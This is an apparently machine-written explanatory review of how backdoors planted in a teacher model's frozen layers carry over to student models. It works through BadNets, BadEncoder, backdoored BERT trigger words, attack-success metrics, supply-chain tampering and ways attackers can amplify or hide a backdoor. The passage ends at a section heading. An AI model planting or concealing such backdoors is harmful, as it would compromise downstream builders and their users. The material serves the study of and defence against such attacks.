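# Hidden behaviours in transfer learning: what a student model inherits from a compromised teacher's frozen layers

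## What does a student model take from its teacher?

Transfer learning builds a machine-learning model for a new task from a model already trained for a different one. The existing model is called the teacher and the new model the student. The usual example is an image classifier, a neural network made of a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives using adjustable values called weights. The last layer gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. To make a student, a builder copies the teacher's layers, replaces the last one with a new layer for the new classes, and trains the student on examples of the new task. The builder seldom knows how the copied layers got their weights. If the teacher's maker, or someone who later tampered with the file, planted a hidden behaviour in those layers, the student may inherit it.

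### Features and head

It helps to write the student as two functions, one inside the other:

student(x) = head(features(x))

The copied layers take an input x, such as a photograph, and compute features(x), a list of numbers that describes it. The classification head, a new last layer, turns that list into class scores. In the simplest case the head is linear, so for each class it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products. A copied layer is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the student trains. When every copied layer is frozen, the student computes exactly the same features(x) as the teacher for any x, and the builder's training data affect only how the head turns those features into scores.

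Small datasets are the main reason for working this way. Salman, Jain and colleagues describe the typical case in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022): a researcher has too few labelled animal pictures to train an accurate classifier from scratch, so they start from a model trained on a large collection. The gain in accuracy can be very large. In *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues built a recogniser for 65 public figures from about 90 pictures of each. It reached 98.55% accuracy when built on layers from VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 faces, compared with 42.31% when the same architecture was trained from random weights.

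The other reason to freeze layers is that training then takes less computation and memory. One chest X-ray classifier in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses a frozen encoder, a model that turns inputs into features for later use. The encoder has 7 billion parameters, while the trained head has about 2.1 million, or 0.03% as many. The small cybersecurity model in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) has an image encoder that was kept frozen by default, partly because freezing it halved the memory needed for intermediate results during training.

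The teacher's old head, which the builder throws away, may be of little use. *Perch 2.0* (2025), a paper on a model for animal sounds, also reports results for an older whale-sound classifier from Google. Used unchanged, that classifier scored 0.612 on one set of recordings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A new classifier trained on the same model's features, using a few labelled examples, scored 0.954. Most of what was useful in the model was in its features, which are the part a student inherits.

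### From a new last layer to full fine-tuning

Freezing everything except the head is called last-layer retraining, linear probing or fixed-feature transfer. Yao, Li and colleagues describe the general case in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019). The builder copies the first N − 1 of a teacher's N layers, adds a new last layer, and freezes the first K. Setting K = N − 1 gives last-layer retraining, which tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended at the time. With a smaller K, the later copied layers can also adapt, and with K = 0 every weight can change, which is full fine-tuning. Even then, the copied layers may change slowly. *DinoDental* (2026), which compares these options on dental images, cut the encoder's learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the weights) to a tenth in its full fine-tuning runs.

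Parameter-efficient fine-tuning does not fit on that line so neatly. In its best-known form, LoRA, the builder leaves a copied weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction beside it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a thin dimension of 8, that means 16,000 trained numbers instead of a million. The teacher's stored weights do not change, but the features do, because the correction alters what the layer outputs. Frozen weights therefore guarantee unchanged features only if nothing trainable sits among the copied layers. (Knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, copies no weights at all.)

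### Frozen encoders in current systems

The same arrangement appears in systems far larger than a classifier with a new last layer. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, often consists of an image encoder, a language model and a projector, a small network that converts image features into a form the language model can process alongside words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined the 400-million-parameter image encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They froze both and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector. On MMMU-Pro, a test with college-level questions about images, the combined system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them.

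Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes image and audio encoders whose weights stayed frozen during pre-training, except in the 12-billion-parameter version, which has no separate encoders. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (2025), Burns, Harrell and colleagues started from a bioacoustics model trained on 14,597 species, almost none of them marine mammals. They trained only linear classifiers on its features, using a few labelled recordings, and these outperformed classifiers built from rival models on most of the underwater tasks.

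Accounts differ on how common freezing is. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes serving as the frozen front end of a vision-language model as a main current use of such encoders, whereas Lee and colleagues write that developers of most current vision-language models update the encoder and the language model together. One reason to unfreeze the encoder is to improve accuracy. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons gave mixed results, but that training the image encoder greatly improved that model's performance on multimodal tasks. Frozen encoders seem to be widespread, though developers who have the resources to train them may well do so.

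### Backdoors, and how to count their success

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The standard image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector of American traffic signs on ordinary photographs and on altered ones, in which stop signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Speed limit was the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered inputs. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on ordinary photographs. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it.

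Researchers summarise such results as an attack success rate, but they define it in different ways. The most familiar version is the *target-class rate*, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure for its backdoors. The count can include images that already belonged to the target class. For example, if a test has two classes with 50 images each, a model with no backdoor that ignores the trigger and classifies 90% of each class correctly will assign 45 + 5 = 50 of the 100 images to the target class, giving a rate of 50%.

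Salman and colleagues use what one might call the *induced-error rate*. They take only the images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, and ask what share of them it gets wrong with the trigger:

Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

where C is the classifier, T adds the trigger and y is the true class. No target class enters the formula, which is convenient when the student's classes differ from the teacher's. On the other hand, a sticker can confuse an honest model simply by being there. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on the signs, their honest detector fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. An induced-error rate therefore means little until one has the same figure for a student of a clean teacher.

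The strictest of the measures is the *flip rate*, which Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report next to the target-class rate. Writing f for the model, δ for the trigger and t for the target class, it is

#{y ≠ t, f(x) ≠ t, f(x + δ) = t} / #{y ≠ t}

The flip rate leaves out every input that truly belongs to the target class and counts, among the rest, those that the model assigns to another class without the trigger and to the target class with it. The honest model in the two-class example scores zero. The two measures differ widely in one of their own comparisons, on tissue images that either contain a tumour or do not, where an older attack had a target-class rate of 57.02% and a flip rate of 1.89%. An intermediate version, the "label flip rate" of *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), also leaves out inputs of the target class but ignores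 how the model classified the others before the trigger was added.

### Quantization as rounding

Some planted faults appear when the user quantizes the model, without any trigger in the input. Quantizing means storing a model's numbers at lower precision, typically 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, and people do it to save memory and time. The largest Gemma 4 model, for example, shrinks from 64 gigabytes at 16 bits to 19.2 gigabytes in the 4-bit format that Google DeepMind provides.

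Quantization works by rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a layer, ignoring its sign, is 1.27. With 8 bits, a common scheme uses the whole numbers from −127 to 127, so one step is 1.27 / 127 = 0.01, and rounding to the nearest step moves no weight by more than 0.005. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so one step is about 0.18 and the error can reach 0.09. A weight of 0.08 becomes 0, while a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.18. Setting the range separately for each filter (a small group of weights within a layer) gives finer steps in filters whose weights are all small.

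Untampered models usually keep their accuracy when their weights are rounded to 8 bits, but less reliably at 4 bits. Hong and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard network, on a 200-class image set and measured 57.5% accuracy at 32 bits, 57.4% at 8 and 44.5% at 4. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a smaller network that was also untampered, fell from 42.4% to 2.0% at 4 bits, so a collapse at 4 bits is not in itself a sign of an attack. A quantization-activated behaviour is planted deliberately, is absent at full precision and appears once the user rounds the weights. It may be a backdoor or a loss of accuracy.

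### Who can tamper with a teacher, and what the builder can see

The maker of a teacher can plant a hidden behaviour in it, and so can anyone able to alter a copy that other people download. Gu and colleagues looked for ways to alter downloads from the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular model repository of 2017. An attacker could edit the wiki page that listed the models and point an entry at a different file, or break into the server that held the file. Users could detect a swap on the server by checking the download against a published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. But 22 of the listings gave no hash, and for one popular model the hash did not match the file. None of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch, which Gu and colleagues attributed to a forgotten update. Even a matching hash does not rule out a hidden behaviour, because the publisher's own file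 may contain one and an attacker who edits the listing can replace the hash too.

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, note that hosting platforms carry many variants of the same network under weak rules, and that nobody can tell a harmful variant from an improved one by inspecting its weights. A single harmful copy could also end up in many other models. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, note that many developers of vision-language models download an encoder such as CLIP because training one costs too much, then freeze it to avoid damaging it. These observations show how attacks could happen but do not document actual attacks.

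The student's builder normally has the teacher's architecture and weights, the publisher's instructions, and clean data for the new task, but does not have the trigger or any altered training images. The builder can easily check clean accuracy, but a competent attacker makes sure that it looks normal. Tests without triggers cannot set off a backdoor, and tests at full precision cannot set off a fault that appears only after rounding. In the threat model of Jin and colleagues, the attacker cannot touch the builder's data or training and has to guess the kind of task in advance. But publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze, and as Yao and colleagues point out, an attacker who publishes the teacher can write that recommendation.

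It is not obvious from this whether a planted behaviour survives the change of task, because the student has a new head whose classes may be unrelated to the teacher's. Would the old trigger still have any effect, and could an attacker direct it towards a class the teacher never had? Would a fault that appears only after quantization show up in a student that somebody else trained at full precision? Even an uncompromised teacher may put the student at risk if attackers can download and study the same frozen layers. A builder worried about these risks needs to know how many layers to retrain, or what to check instead, and the drawbacks of each.

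## Why does retraining the last layer leave the frozen layers' behaviour in place?

The frozen layers compute the same features in the student as in the teacher, so a trigger that changes the teacher's features changes the student's in exactly the same way, however the builder trains the last layer. The effect on the student's answer is less certain, because it depends on what the features become and what the new last layer has learned about features like those.

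### Equal features, equal answers

In the extreme case, the attacker has trained the teacher so that the frozen layers output one fixed list of numbers, v, whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the input contains:

features(x + trigger) = v for every x

If the frozen layers map every triggered input to the same vector v, the student outputs head(v) whether the image shows a cat, a truck or a face. The head is a function, so it always produces the same output for v, whether it is linear or has many layers. Retraining the head can change which class it assigns to v, but all triggered inputs will still get the same class.

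Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, built language models on this principle. They trained BERT, a widely used text encoder, to produce a preset list of numbers at the position that classifiers normally read whenever a text contained a chosen trigger word. The attacker cannot know in advance which class that list will lead to, because this depends on the new dataset and the new head's random starting weights. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers with different preset lists, hoping they would lead to different classes. After fine-tuning, eight triggers together reached an average of 95% of the classes in a four-class news task, but only 67.8% in a nine-class task. Using sixteen triggers raised the nine-class figure to 82%.

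*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) shows the head's role more directly, in an experiment with images. The attack altered an image encoder so that it gave triggered images nearly the same features as a reference photograph of a truck. A new head, a small network with two hidden layers, was then trained on the encoder's features. With one reference photograph, the student classified 99.73% of triggered images as trucks. With two other truck photographs, the figures were 11.64% and 0.23%, compared with 10.38% for a student of a clean encoder. The attack tied the trigger to particular features in all three cases, but the head determined which class those features received, and it recognised the first photograph as a truck and misclassified the other two.

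In practice, the features of triggered inputs are close to v but not identical to it. Suppose that at v the linear head scores class t higher than another class j by m, and let w_t and w_j be the two classes' weight vectors. If an input's features lie at a distance ε from v, this lead can shrink by at most ε‖w_t − w_j‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The head still predicts t as long as this product is smaller than m for every rival class j. Small differences between triggered inputs' features therefore change the prediction only if v is close to a boundary between classes.

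### What training does to an unused direction

Many backdoors preserve more of the input, and their triggers are often more realistically described as adding a roughly fixed shift, u, to the input's existing features. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) supports this description for one family of image networks. Its experiments used a known trigger to identify a direction in the internal features that corresponded to the backdoor. Removing that direction from the weights removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy.

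With a linear head, a shift u in the features changes the score of class j by w_j·u (the sum of each weight times the matching part of the shift), so the effect depends on the new head's weights along u. The builder's images contain no triggers, so their features may have no component along u.

Salman and colleagues give a short argument about what training does in such a case. Take a linear classifier with weights w and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. For a training example x_i with label y_i, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is

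(σ(w·x_i) − y_i) x_i

where σ turns a score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, the size of the error. Each step therefore adds some multiple of a training example to the weights, and after any number of steps

w_end = w_start + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_n x_n

for some numbers c₁ to c_n. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the data. Now suppose that u is at right angles to every training example, so that u·x_i = 0 for all of them. The added terms contribute nothing along u, and

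w_end·u = w_start·u

Training has not changed the classifier's sensitivity to the direction u. Such directions must exist whenever there are fewer training examples than numbers in each input.

In the example of Salman and colleagues, w_start is the teacher's own classifier, so a planted sensitivity survives at full strength. Usually, though, the student's builder has discarded the teacher's head. A new head starts from random weights or from zero, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, and Salman and colleagues also used a random new last layer in their experiments. The equation still holds for such a head, but w_start·u is now a random number or zero. The argument therefore proves that clean training will not correct a sensitivity along u, but not that the new head has one.

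The argument is stronger for full fine-tuning, where the copied layers do start from the teacher's weights. Kumar and colleagues show this for a network of two linear layers, where an input x has features Bx and B is a weight matrix. Fine-tuning changes how B maps inputs in the span of the training data, but leaves Bu unchanged for any u orthogonal to that span. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) adds that new heads often start with small weights, in which case most of the learning may happen in the head while the encoder changes relatively little. Deep networks are not linear, so these results give a reason to expect some persistence in them but do not prove it.

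### A worked example with three features

Suppose that the frozen layers output three features. Clean images of class A have features (1, 0, 0), and clean images of class B have (0, 1, 0). The third feature responds only to the trigger, and the teacher's old head used it to assign triggered images to the target class. The builder discards that head and trains a new one, which ends up with these weights:

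- class A: (2, −2, r)
- class B: (−2, 2, s)

The third feature was 0 in every training image, so r and s still have their random starting values. In this example, r = 0.1 and s = −0.3. The table shows an image of class B with several versions of the trigger.

| Trigger's effect | Features | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no trigger | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 2 | B, by 4 |
| adds 5 to the third feature | (0, 1, 5) | −1.5 | 0.5 | B, by 2 |
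| adds 15 to the third feature | (0, 1, 15) | −0.5 | −2.5 | A, by 2 |
| adds 15, but r = s = 0 | (0, 1, 15) | −2 | 2 | B, by 4 |
| replaces the features | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | −2 | A, by 4 |

A trigger that adds t to the third feature reduces B's lead to 4 − (r − s)t, or 4 − 0.4t in this example, so the answer changes from B to A once t exceeds 10. If r and s were equal, the trigger would change both scores by the same amount and the answer would stay the same. If s were larger than r, the trigger would increase B's lead and could cause A images to be classified as B. An attacker who publishes the teacher before the head exists cannot know which case will apply.

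In the last row, however, the trigger gives a B image the features of a clean A image, and r and s don't matter. Any head that classifies clean A images correctly will also classify the triggered B image as A.

The starting values in the example are also rather large. By default, PyTorch, a common training library, draws the weights of a linear layer with 512 inputs from between about −0.044 and 0.044. The difference r − s is then at most 0.088, so a trigger acting on one unused feature would have to add more than 45 to overturn a lead of 4. A trigger that moves many unused features is more likely to succeed. If it added 15 to each of a hundred of them, the random contributions would partly cancel, leaving a typical change in the lead of about 5.4 in either direction. A little under a quarter of all heads would then classify B images as A, and about as many would classify A images as B.

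Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, reduces even weights that the data never affect. With learning rate η and decay λ, it multiplies such a weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, so after T steps the fraction left is (1 − ηλ)^T. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for the first layer of a simple nonlinear network. If ηλ is 0.001 and T is 5,000, about 0.7% of the weight remains, and the trigger in the example would have to add roughly 1,500 instead of 10. Weak decay, however, has little effect. The settings Salman and colleagues used to fine-tune a cat-and-dog classifier on 970 images would have shrunk an untouched weight by less than 0.1% over the whole run.

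Melamed and colleagues also prove that where unused directions greatly outnumber the network's neurons, leftover starting weights are enough for a single small change, in the same direction for every input, to flip the network's answers. This may seem to contradict the example, but they calculate the direction of that change from the trained weights. Somebody who has the finished student could do the same, whereas a backdoor's author has to fix the trigger beforehand.

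### Which features the new head uses

A hidden behaviour therefore passes reliably to the student only if it changes features that the new head has learned to use. If it changes only features that are inactive in the new task, its effect depends on the head's starting values and may be zero.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, have an exact formula that makes the same point without the all-or-nothing features of the example. They consider two classes whose inputs form overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a linear classifier trained on clean data only. The share of triggered inputs from one class that the classifier assigns to the other is

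Φ(−S − aρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how far apart the classes are, and a is the strength of the trigger, both relative to the noise in the data. The alignment ρ runs from −1 to 1 and compares the trigger's direction with the direction that separates the classes. With S = 2 and ρ = 0, the share is 2.3% however strong the trigger is, the same as the ordinary error rate. With ρ = −0.5 and a = 8, it is 97.7%, although nobody has tampered with this classifier's training. Seddik and Seddik reasonably do not count that as a backdoor, because in their setting the trigger makes an input look like the other class. In a student, however, an attacker may have trained the frozen layers so that a harmless-looking sticker makes an input look like the other class to the head. The student then inherits a backdoor even though nobody has tampered with the head's training.

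Unlike the worked example, their model has some noise in every direction of the data, so training eventually drives the weight on a useless feature to zero instead of leaving it at its starting value. Real features probably fall between these two cases. With a squared-error loss, training corrects a feature's weight at a speed proportional to the average square of that feature in the data. If a feature is a hundredth the size of the others, training corrects its weight ten thousand times more slowly, and a short run may leave that weight almost unchanged.

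Some evidence suggests that ordinary backdoors do use such quiet features. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study of poisoned linear classifiers, concludes that a trigger of fixed strength works best along directions in which the data vary little, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract it. An attacker who chooses the most effective trigger of a given strength may therefore end up with one that a student's clean data give the new head no training signal to counter. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports measurements from image networks that are consistent with this. The channels (groups of related features) behind conventional backdoors contributed much less on clean images than those behind a backdoor designed to respond to ordinary image content, whose channels were generally close to the normal range.

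In the most direct test, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, planted four kinds of backdoor in a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, then retrained only its last layer on clean pictures of the same classes. When the attacker had altered at least 10% of the original training images, retraining cut the target-class rate to below 5% for all four. When the attacker had altered 1% or 0.5%, retraining did not lower the average rate, which was 89.9% before and 90.9% after.

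Min and colleagues explain the difference by examining the features. In two-dimensional maps for one attack, triggered images formed their own cluster after heavy poisoning but were mixed with clean images of the target class after light poisoning. The mixed case resembles the last row of the table, where no accurate head can separate a triggered B from a clean A. Such maps can distort distances, so they are suggestive evidence, but the retraining results are consistent with them.

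The separate cluster fits the span argument less well. Min and colleagues did not reset the head before this retraining, so it began with the compromised weights, and a backdoor entirely outside the span of the clean data should have survived. The most likely explanation is that the backdoor lay partly within that span. Their network passes only 512 features to its head, so a thousand or so clean images can easily vary in every direction, and the high learning rates, between 0.3 and 0.7, would have helped to correct even the directions in which the images varied little.

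## Does an ordinary backdoor in the teacher affect a student trained for another task?

In the simplest backdoors, the attacker chooses a trigger and a wrong answer for the teacher's own task, without planning for students. Someone who reuses the teacher discards its head, which produced the wrong answer, but the frozen layers still respond to the trigger. In several experiments on images and text, that response was enough to make many of the student's answers wrong, usually in a way the attacker had not chosen.

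### From American to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested this with their American traffic-sign detector. They seem to have used a version trained to give a random wrong answer, instead of always "speed limit", when a sign carried the yellow square. With the square in place, this network classified only 1.3% of American signs correctly.

They then acted as an unsuspecting user who wants to sort Swedish signs into five classes. They froze the network's five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and trained the three fully connected layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. This is much more than retraining the last layer. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the frozen layers held about 3.7 million weights and the new ones about 54.5 million, so roughly 94% of the student's weights were new. As a control, they built a second student the same way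 from an American network with no backdoor.

| Student of | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the square | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| an honest teacher | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| a backdoored teacher | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

The square reduced the accuracy of the backdoored teacher's student by about 11 percentage points more than that of the honest teacher's student. This is a clear effect, though far weaker than in the backdoored teacher itself, which got almost every triggered sign wrong. The induced-error rate is the share of signs classified correctly without the square that are misclassified with it. For the backdoored teacher's student, this rate is at least 17.8%, because accuracy fell by 13.3 points from 74.9%. The corresponding minimum for the honest teacher's student is 3.4%. Both true rates could be higher, since the square may also have corrected some errors.

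The square's effect differed greatly between classes, which the averages don't show. On warning signs, it lowered the accuracy of the clean teacher's student by 17.3 points, from 68.1% to 50.8%. The backdoored teacher's student lost 22.6 points on those signs, so most of its loss was probably unrelated to the backdoor. On information signs, the clean teacher's student did slightly better with the square, while the backdoored teacher's student fell from 74.0% to 62.4%.

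Gu and colleagues traced the effect to three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer. In the American network these neurons were active only when the square was present, and they also responded to squares on Swedish signs. To strengthen the attack, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k before the transfer, and trained a new Swedish student for each value of k.

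| k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the square | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

Raising k has much the same effect as a stronger trigger in the three-feature example. Clean accuracy also fell as k rose, presumably because the amplified neurons responded a little to ordinary signs. The most worrying value is probably k = 10, where the gap had already grown to 21.6 points but clean accuracy was only 1.4 points below that of the honest teacher's student, a difference few builders would notice. Beyond k = 50 the gap hardly grew, and clean accuracy was at least 10 points below that of the honest teacher's student.

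The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 25%, which seems to refer to k = 20, where triggered accuracy was 25.1 points lower than in the honest teacher's student. Without amplification, it was 8.6 points lower. An attacker who amplifies neurons is also preparing the teacher for reuse, so the first row, which has no amplification, is the fairest measure of an ordinary backdoor.

### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

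Salman and colleagues planted a milder pattern and tested it on more tasks. They started from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 118 of which are kinds of dog. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures, for example a tenth of them (about 1% of ImageNet), and left every label unchanged. The teacher could therefore learn to associate the yellow square with dogs.

Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the teacher and trained a new last layer on clean pictures for each new task. The target datasets included aircraft, food, flowers and cars, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training pictures. They froze the copied weights but let the network update its batch-norm statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale features, so the student's features were close to the teacher's but not identical.

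In every target dataset that Salman and colleagues plotted, the square caused more errors in students of the altered teacher than in students of a teacher trained on unaltered ImageNet. They repeated each comparison five times. Further tests with other standard image networks, all transferred to the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, gave the same result when the layers were frozen. They present the error rates in bar charts without a table of values, so their evidence shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its exact size.

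When Salman and colleagues put the square on more of the dog pictures, the teacher became more sensitive to it, but the students' error rates followed no clear trend. Even a small share of altered pictures was enough for some effect to carry over. One possible reason is that part of the teacher's sensitivity lies in its old head, which the builder discards. That head can rely more heavily on the square as the square becomes a better clue to "dog", while the features that respond to the square may need only a few examples to form.

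*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports a similar mismatch. Weaker attacks carried over to new datasets better than stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger ones fitted the teacher's training data too closely. Several attacks carried over to some extent from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, whose pictures are small and simple, but most failed in the opposite direction. *TrojanZoo* suggests that a network trained on complex pictures still extracts useful features from simple ones, and that its response to the trigger carries over with those features. A builder therefore can't judge how vulnerable a student is from the attack success rate in its teacher.

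Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the effect through the student's training data. They added the yellow square to pictures from all the target classes at random, so that it gave no information about the right answer. With the layers frozen, this did not fully remove the extra errors, though it did once every layer could change. (*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* likewise found that fairly minor changes to the data could correct biases that fine-tuned models had inherited.)

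If the square only added the same shift to every picture's features, a new head could learn to ignore it. But the square may also overwrite features that the head needs, as in the last row of the three-feature example, and retraining the head can't restore them. That would explain the remaining errors. Only a builder who already knows the trigger can use this remedy.

### Where the triggered inputs go

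Both experiments count errors, so their results don't show which wrong answer the student gives. A student that classifies aircraft has no dog class. A student trained on CIFAR-10 has one, but its induced-error rate would be the same whether it labelled the triggered pictures as dogs or ships.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, looked at the answers themselves, mostly in language models. They planted backdoors in four text encoders by altering 1% of the training examples, replacing the first word with a trigger such as "Trump" and changing the label to the target class. The resulting teachers assigned close to 100% of inputs containing the trigger to the target class. The researchers then discarded the head, froze the encoder and trained a new head on clean data for an unrelated task.

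One of these tasks was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 subject categories. The table gives the results for BERT with "Trump" as the trigger. The teachers had learned to classify either film reviews or news stories.

| Teacher's target class | Student's most common answer with the trigger | Share with the trigger | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (reviews) | Album | 80.84% | 19.24% |
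| Negative (reviews) | Animal | 99.88% | 6.09% |
| Business (news) | Company | 100.00% | 10.82% |
| Sports (news) | Athlete | 99.99% | 7.98% |
| World (news) | Office Holder | 99.94% | 9.54% |
| Sci/Tech (news) | Animal | 98.87% | 17.01% |

In five of the six cases, the student gave almost all triggered texts the same answer. Backdoor training probably caused this by pushing the features of triggered texts close together. Two-dimensional maps of the features fit this explanation, since they show triggered and clean texts in clearly separate groups.

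The student's answer is harder to predict. Company, Athlete and Office Holder have an obvious connection to the teacher's target class, but Animal has none to Negative or Sci/Tech. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similar meanings are not the root cause. An attacker might guess the result for some pairs of tasks, but could not rely on being right.

A backdoor with no target class, designed only to cause mistakes in the teacher, can still make the student strongly favour one class when the trigger is present. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave triggered news stories random wrong labels, much as in the traffic-sign attack. A student trained to classify film reviews then assigned 99.3% of triggered reviews to one of its two classes, compared with 51.8% of clean ones.

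The effect was weaker in their only image experiment, which transferred a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. With the trigger, the student classified 42.88% of pictures as a 9, up from 4.21% without it, and almost none as 0, 4 or 6. It spread the remaining pictures mostly over four other digits.

Some of the text students barely reacted either. Zhang and colleagues measure the overall shift as

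D = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

where P(c) is the share of triggered inputs that the student assigns to class c, and Q(c) is the share of clean inputs. D is zero when the shares are equal. It was 2.79 for the Animal result in the second row of the table, but only 0.03 when they used BART, another text encoder, with the same encyclopedia task, the same trigger and Positive as the target. D can also miss errors altogether. If a trigger made a student swap its two answers on a balanced test, every correct answer would become wrong and D would still be zero.

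Some of the students also classified poorly without any trigger. The encyclopedia test had equal numbers of entries in each class, yet the student in the Animal example assigned 17.44% of clean entries to Album and 1.41% to Written Work. The shares alone imply that at least about a fifth of its clean answers were wrong. A careful builder might have rejected that encoder because of the student's low accuracy.

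These side effects are a problem for the attacker, because a user might notice that every text with a certain word gets the same odd answer. Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can suppress them by also training the encoder on a few other tasks, in which triggered texts keep their correct labels. For a student that sorted shop listings with BERT, this lowered D from 0.964 to 0.001, even though the attacker had not used the student's task. A student trained for an unrelated task may therefore be unaffected by an ordinary backdoor because the attacker wanted to keep the backdoor hidden.

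The backdoor still carried over to students whose task was nearly the same as the teacher's. When Zhang and colleagues trained new heads to judge the sentiment of other film-related texts, the target-class rate ranged from 61.5% to 96.1%. The effect at the lower end is smaller than it looks, because the dataset had two equally common classes and an unaffected student could have scored about 50%.

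### Missing controls and newer encoders

In the two image studies, the yellow square does more harm to students of compromised teachers than to students of honest ones. But neither study reports how a different sticker affects the same students, so the altered teachers may have become more fragile towards patches in general, not only towards the yellow square. Yellow may also be a poor choice of colour, since Salman and colleagues found that honest ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls.

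Zhang and colleagues compare texts with and without the trigger in the same student, so they don't show how much the word "Trump" would have changed the answers of a student built on an encoder without a backdoor. But the word alone can't explain why the most common answer changed with the target class they had given the teacher, since the word was the same in every row of the table.

The evidence on more recent encoders is thinner. Zhang and colleagues extended their tests to two language models with a little over a billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. A student built on one of them, OPT-1.3B, divided clean tweets evenly between two classes but assigned 98.8% of triggered tweets to a single class. On a medical task, though, the same model showed almost no shift (D = 0.003).

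*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect less transfer in some cases from encoders that learn from pictures and their captions. Such a model can classify a picture without a trained head by comparing the picture's features with those of each class name. Altering one in 10,000 training examples created a backdoor that worked half the time on this kind of classifier. But a new linear head on the same model's features was sometimes not vulnerable even when the original classifier was. The paper does not explain the difference. A possible explanation is that the trigger moved a picture's features towards the text features of the target class in a direction that the new head did not use.

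Recent studies of image encoders tend to use attacks designed to persist when the encoder is reused, so they are a poor guide to ordinary backdoors. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), for instance, tests a detection method on BadEncoder (the attack with the truck photographs) and on three other attacks on the encoder itself. Few studies seem to have run tests like Gu and colleagues', which compared a teacher containing an ordinary backdoor with a clean one, on the large frozen encoders in current vision-language models.

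## Can a backdoor be built to reach a chosen class in the student?

An ordinary backdoor can make a student give wrong answers, but the attacker can rarely choose which ones. Yao and colleagues designed an attack, the latent backdoor, that gives the attacker this choice. It ties the trigger to the internal features of a class the teacher does not have, and it starts to work once somebody builds a student that has that class.

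In one published example, the teacher is a face recogniser with no class for Elon Musk. An attacker alters it so that any face with a certain tattoo produces the features of Musk's face. Tests of the teacher's outputs can't reveal this, because "Musk" is not among them. If Tesla later builds its own recogniser on this teacher and adds Musk as a class, ordinary training on clean photographs completes the backdoor. The new last layer learns that those features mean "Musk", so the system will mistake anyone with the tattoo for him.

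### Planting the features of a missing class

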